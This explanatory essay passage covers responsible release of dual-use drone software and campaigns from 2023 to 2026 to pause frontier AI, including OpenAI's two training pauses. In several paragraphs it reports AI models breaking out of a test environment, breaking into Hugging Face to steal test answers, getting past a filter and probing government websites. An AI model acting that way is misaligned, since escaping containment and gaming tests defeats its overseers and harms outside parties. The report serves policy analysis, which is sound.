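The roadmap relies on persuasion and calls for a change of culture more than for new regulation. Boulanin had already judged self-governance insufficient in a 2025 report. The two positions are compatible if the roadmap is a first step, but a drone programmer who ignores it will face no consequences unless a funder, publisher or government imposes them.

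### Scoring a drone-navigation package

To decide how much protection a piece of work needs, Righetti and Boulanin suggest a risk matrix. The author rates the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two numbers. Their example of a matrix looks like this:

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 1** | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium |
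| **Likelihood 2** | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, high |
| **Likelihood 3** | 3, medium | 6, high | 9, high |

They score no real software, so the ratings that follow are invented. Suppose that a university team has written a package that lets a drone find its way by camera when it has no GPS signal. It is finished, tested and well documented, so someone could put it into a weapon with little effort, and the team rates the likelihood at 3. Many people could use it in many places, so severity is also 3. If the team gives the package only to approved users, it might lower the likelihood to 2, while the harm from any misuse stays the same:

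$$\text{open: } 3 \times 3 = 9 \qquad \text{controlled access: } 2 \times 3 = 6$$

The matrix is ambiguous about the team's score of 6. The grid labels it high, but the caption includes it in both the medium band (4 to 6) and the high band (6 to 9). Medium risk calls for measures to reduce it, which the team has just taken, so it could go ahead. High risk calls for drastic action or for avoiding the risk altogether, so the team might have to withhold the package even from approved farmers and rescuers. The grid and caption also differ on 3, which is low in one and medium in the other. A committee that adopted the matrix would have to resolve both inconsistencies before scoring anything.

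The team could reach a clearer result by also removing the function that lets a drone home in on a moving object. That might lower severity to 2, which would make the score 4, or medium on either reading. But the wildlife biologists who wanted to follow a herd would lose the function too.

A corrected matrix would still have two problems. The ratings are rough judgements, so a 6 does not mean two thirds of the danger of a 9. The likelihood rating should also depend on what else is available. If an equally good program is already free online, controlling access to this one hardly changes the chance that somebody will build the weapon, so the score should stay close to 9 even after the paperwork is done. Righetti and Boulanin ask authors to weigh benefits as well, and to involve people with different interests, since a company, a professor and a possible victim may score the same package very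 differently.

### Who loses access

Each additional control unintentionally excludes some people. The list below is inferred from how the controls work, because nobody seems to have counted the users who gave up.

| Control | What users have to do | Who is likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment published with the code | Nothing | Nobody |
| Licence that forbids military use | Decide whether their use is allowed | Small firms without a lawyer, rescue services run by the armed forces |
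| Registration with a stated purpose | Prove their identity | Hobbyists, school pupils, students without a university account |
| Approval by the owner | Apply and wait | Rescue teams in an emergency, small farms, researchers at universities the owner has never heard of |
| Version with fewer functions | Do without the rest | Farmers who adapt drones for spraying, researchers who need the missing part |
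| No release | Write their own | Everyone without the money or skill |

Researchers in poorer countries are at a disadvantage at several of these steps. They are less likely to have a well-known employer, a contact on the team or the money for a commercial substitute, and some live in countries that a cautious reviewer would associate with conflict. They also get less help with the forms. Boulanin and colleagues found that civil society's guidance on responsible AI is predominantly in English. Small and medium-sized firms told the researchers that they felt far less able than the big AI companies to deal with dual-use concerns.

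Registration is probably the strictest requirement that most harmless users would accept for an ordinary drone software package. It takes minutes, leaves the whole program available, and gives the owner a name to investigate if something goes wrong. An army could register under a false name, but it could also lie in a longer application. Requiring approval makes more sense for a small number of finished, dangerous components, such as software that picks out and follows a person, where a week's wait would do less damage than open release.

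### Whether armies need the authors' help

An obvious objection to these limits is that a determined army can copy the software or write its own. Ukraine had a few drone makers in 2022 and now has hundreds, which build several hundred thousand drones a month, according to a report by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group. Ukraine's workshops load Ukrainian software onto their flight controllers. The industry still depends on China for the lithium in its batteries and the neodymium in its motors, and the institute warns that Beijing could cut off such supplies by refusing an export licence. Ukraine can therefore replace a programmer who refuses to help much more easily than it can replace a battery supplier.

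Anyone who copies the code must still adapt it to new hardware, repair faults and teach soldiers to use it. At the July 2026 hackathon, the founder of the drone maker Neros said that integrating each new payload took weeks and had to be repeated for every aircraft. Competing companies sent engineers there to solve this problem, which they would not have done if it were trivial. When ArduPilot's developers decline to help with a weapon, they leave some of that work to the army or its contractors.

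When volunteers refuse to help military users, a state can usually afford to buy that help, because companies sell military versions of open drone software with support included. The refusal therefore mostly moves the work to a business. It may matter more to small groups such as the Islamic State, which relied on commercial drones and freely available control software. Such groups have few engineers and cannot easily hire a defence company, so good documentation and an easy installer help them more than they help the Pentagon. Students and small rescue teams depend on these things for the same reason, so authors cannot make their software harder for amateurs to misuse without also hindering peaceful users.

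Withholding updates also weakens security, because updates fix security holes as well as add functions. Righetti and Boulanin report that most ROS users admit to investing too little in security. If a project cut off a whole country to punish its army, it would leave that country's hospital and warehouse robots open to attack. The project could reduce this harm by releasing security fixes to everyone and new functions only to registered users, but then someone, in a project like ArduPilot usually an unpaid volunteer, would have to maintain two versions.

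## Researchers call for a pause in frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Campaigns for a pause in AI seek to intervene before a company trains a model, whereas the makers of drone software could do little about copies that people already had. The campaigns concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which few companies can afford to build. People outside these companies led the first appeals. In 2026 more than a thousand of the companies' employees joined them in calling for a pause, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training.

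### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

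The letter did not say how to measure "more powerful". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring the computation used in training and stopping runs above some threshold. The pause would not affect other AI research or systems already on the market. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who gave up their own experiments, most signatories were not training models that the pause would stop.

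No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported the letter. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI.

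The laboratories did make promises about safety. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, printed in TIME, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments in July, and by October it was developing a framework for judging dangerous abilities, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023). None of this required the laboratories to pause. But no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before late September, so someone looking only at products might have thought the laboratories had complied with the letter. The letter's demand for verification mattered because products alone could not show whether they had.

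### From a request to a rule

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four ways to organise a halt when a model fails a safety test. Developers could stop voluntarily under public pressure, or agree beforehand when to stop. They could hire a single auditor and all pause if any one company's model failed. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Since 2023, public appeals have moved towards calling for a pause required by law.

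| Date | Who signed | Who would act | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Researchers, executives and members of the public | Laboratories, or governments if they failed | A halt of at least six months above GPT-4 |
| October 2025 | Scientists and public figures, then the public | Lawmakers, by implication | A ban on superintelligence |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | The US government, with other countries | The means to slow down later |
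| October 2026 | About 400 scientists | An international body | Containment rules and a register of failures |

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and politicians of the left and right. The Future of Life Institute, again the organiser, distinguished superintelligence from AI tools that could help solve pressing problems. But a ban with no end date gives a company little guidance about the model it plans to train next month, because nobody knows which model will be the last safe one. *An International Agreement to Prevent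 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Later that month, on 28 July, employees of several competing AI companies used the petition "Pacing the Frontier" to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They worried that AI systems might design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

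Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count from the first evening that found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff as listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%). The share among researchers was probably higher, since LinkedIn's totals include salespeople and lawyers. About a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day.

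Employees had practical reasons to turn to the government. Rivals that agree to limit their output may break US antitrust law, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed. A company that stops alone also has no way to check whether the others have stopped. By September, OpenAI too was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

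On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said that voluntary commitments were not enough. The month before, six companies had signed a White House accord that had no formal means of enforcement. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the scientists wanted an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious failures. Developers would at first have to isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. David Lie of the University of Toronto, one of the signatories, said they had consulted AI and security researchers, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Canada's AI minister had recently suggested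 a similar "technology stability board".

Governments thus gained a larger role in each plan, while the two appeals of 2026 asked for less than a halt. That probably made the appeals easier to sign, but it also means neither tested whether researchers would give up any of their own work.

### A pledge that depends on rivals

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race? A Conditional Pledge Mechanism*, posted online in 2026, proposes a pledge for employees of frontier AI laboratories. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier laboratory signed too. Signatories could take leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal does not set K or N. It lists seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and cites the mirror-life renunciation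 as an inspiration.

The plan would start with a survey to find out whether employees would accept any version of the pledge. If so, a website would collect real names, check each person's employer and publish only a running total for each unnamed laboratory. The names would become public once every laboratory's total reached N.

Suppose that there are three laboratories, with N set at 40 and K at three months. The figures are invented.

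| Laboratory | Researchers | Signatures so far | Share who would stop if two more sign at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| B | 1,500 | 65 | 4.3% |
| C | 200 | 38 | 20% |

So far 193 people have signed, but all of them keep working because laboratory C is two signatures short of its threshold. If two more people there sign, 195 people will stop work for three months. A threshold on total signatures, say 120, would already have started the walkout, but laboratory C could have supplied none of them and carried on as usual.

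The condition removes the risk of stopping alone. To see what it does to each person's incentives, suppose that a researcher values a field-wide slowdown at 10 and puts the personal cost of stopping at 4. Stopping alone achieves nothing and costs 4. Under the pledge the results are:

| Other signatures at the researcher's laboratory, if the other laboratories have enough | Researcher signs | Researcher doesn't sign |
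|---|---|---|
| Fewer than N − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly N − 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| N or more | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |

Signing is therefore safe, and worthwhile for anyone whose signature might be decisive. But once a laboratory has enough signatures, its other employees do better by not signing and letting their colleagues make the sacrifice. The published totals would make this easier, since people could see when their laboratory already had enough signatures.

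The pledge could also be blocked by a single company, because if too few people at xAI or DeepSeek signed, nobody anywhere would stop work. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the July petition, and signing that required far less sacrifice than a walkout would. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the threshold easier to reach, but it might deter Western researchers who fear helping a competitor.

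Checking employment without alerting an employer is another unsolved problem, and according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Someone on an H-1B visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Employees at Chinese companies might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. Nothing would stop signatories from going back to work early, although their names would be public by then.

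Even a successful walkout might not slow development much. In the example, B would keep more than 95% of its researchers. A reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on people, and the reply conceded that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was already writing most of the code for the company's own software. For the walkout to do more than attract attention, N would probably have to be a share of each laboratory's key staff rather than a fixed number.

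### OpenAI's two pauses

Only one frontier developer is known to have stopped training for safety reasons in 2026. Its management decided on both pauses without an employee vote, and employees who would have preferred to continue had to stop too.

| | Summer pause, announced on 18 August | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter and reached a public chatbot |
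| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | 20 September to 1 October |
| Work during the pause | Strengthening research systems and extending monitoring | Closing the gap and attacking the system to look for others |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. It often involves running code or using the internet, so it carries more risk of a breakout than the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published its account of the first pause, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the two weeks were over. But its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra experiments were waiting to move to more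 secure computers.

In September OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. It widened the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The wider pause lasted about six days. It ended on 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

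OpenAI has said little about what the pauses delayed. In August it wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say which projects were delayed or for how long. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. In December it mentioned a competitive disadvantage and proposed that all laboratories prove their safeguards are adequate at agreed levels of AI ability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to slow down.

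Both were repairs after accidents, and together they took less than a month. They show that a company can stop and restart its most important training, which some people had doubted a commercial laboratory would ever do. They are much weaker evidence about a six-month pause, because OpenAI chose the scope, decided when the work was safe and knew it would soon resume.

### Which research a threshold would spare

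A limit on computation would have spared nearly all AI research in 2023. Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training a language model as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of words, word fragments or, for a genome model, DNA letters in the training data.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small university model (invented) | 1 billion | 20 billion word fragments | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
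| Evo 2, the genome model | 40 billion | 9 trillion letters | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | – | – | about $2 \times 10^{25}$ |

The university model is more than 100,000 times below GPT-4's level. Even Evo 2, one of the largest models in biology, would have been allowed, since it is at a ninth of that level.

The margin shrinks if regulators lower the limit as methods improve. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match GPT-4 with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so regulators would have to lower the limit to that figure to keep it at the same level of ability. A year later the limit would fall to $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ and cover a model trained with as much computation as Evo 2, which can't write a sentence or break into a computer. If regulators left the limit unchanged, Evo 2 would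 stay below it, but so would increasingly capable general models. Applying the limit only to general-purpose models would avoid most of this problem.

A threshold based on ability fits the danger more closely but is harder to apply, because nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August, after the breakout, that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Such a threshold can also restrict work beyond the models it is meant for. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to all its other cyber-related work too, presumably including work that would help defenders. Under the October proposal, a university group that tests models on security tasks would have to meet containment standards written with large companies in mind. Isolated computers are a reasonable requirement for studying a self-spreading program, but they would be a heavier burden for someone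 who studies how an AI agent handles ordinary websites.

### Safety research, medicine and science

A pause would prevent safety researchers from studying newer models, and some dangerous behaviour appears only in those. For example, researchers could not have investigated a model's escape to Hugging Face using a model too weak to escape. But existing models offer years of work. A signatory at Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters", a problem that is also unsolved for current models.

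The value of extra time may also have grown. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who thought that pausing for a year at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but who had since seen AI agents greatly speed up the best safety researchers. If so, six months with today's models would produce more safety research than six months did in 2019. A pause would have this benefit only if it stopped training but left researchers free to use the models. Right after the July breach, OpenAI stopped its research models from running in any experiment that could execute code or reach the internet. It then gave safety work priority in moving to the new systems, a sensible rule that could be adopted in other pauses.

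Medicine and science would keep the tools they have. A hospital could go on using an existing model to read scans, and a chemist could train a specialised one below the limit. They would forgo whatever the next general models could have done, but nobody can say what discoveries those models would have led to. One OpenAI employee who signed the July petition also promised to resist a permanent pause, citing the goal of "eliminating death and disease".

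The US government affected users more directly in the summer of 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models entirely for several weeks, as Nolan reports. Anyone using them for research had to switch or wait. The 2023 letter had avoided this by exempting products already on sale. For a scientist in the middle of a project, losing a working model is worse than getting its successor six months late.

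### Open weights during a pause

None of these pauses would affect open weights that have already been released. Universities could still study and adapt capable models, usually with far less computation than the original training took. But existing misuse would also continue, and containment rules for laboratories would not apply to private copies.

A pause by the leading companies alone would also let open models catch up. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that six months was too short for that. By 2026 the gap was smaller, by one estimate. The reader who commented on the conditional pledge put the laboratories they trusted least two to five months behind the leader. The institute's plan could still work in principle, because it required every important developer to stop, but a single release of model weights could undo it.

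Companies disagree about how to treat future releases. Willison describes a July 2026 letter defending open weights, which Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban, but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. A pause that ignored distillation would let outsiders copy much of the leaders' progress without large training runs. But a broad rule against it could stop students from saving money by training a small model on a large model's answers, which is common and harmless.

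### Whether a delay makes people safer

Some rough arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that future AI would save two million lives a year and that a six-month pause delays this by six months, at a cost of one million lives. Set against a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, the pause breaks even if it reduces the probability of that catastrophe by

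$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0125\%$$

or one chance in 8,000. Anyone who thinks that a pause would lower the risk by even one percentage point should accept a much larger loss of medical progress. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in this spirit that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. Delayed benefits can still arrive later, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction.

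The calculation holds only if a pause lowers the risk, and competition between developers could prevent that. Anthropic, quoted in Lawfare, thinks that one laboratory's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could increase the risk, in which case the million lives would be lost for nothing. President Trump made a similar argument about countries in September, when he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. He had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, which is much less than verifying a pause but could be a start.

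Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign their October letter, attributes the recent breakouts mainly to engineering failures. The September incident partly supports him, since OpenAI found a specific hole in a filter and closed it. But the company had tightened its controls only weeks earlier, and its engineers still had not found all the holes. If models improve at finding such holes faster than people improve at closing them, repairs after each accident will not be enough.

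The competition argument is strong against a pause by one company but much weaker against a pause that covers every major developer and that outsiders can verify. Nobody has yet built the means to verify one. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down", but he did not ask his employer to stop alone. The July petition's request to prepare for verification is therefore modest but useful, because the preparation would hinder little peaceful research and does not require people to agree first on how large the danger is.
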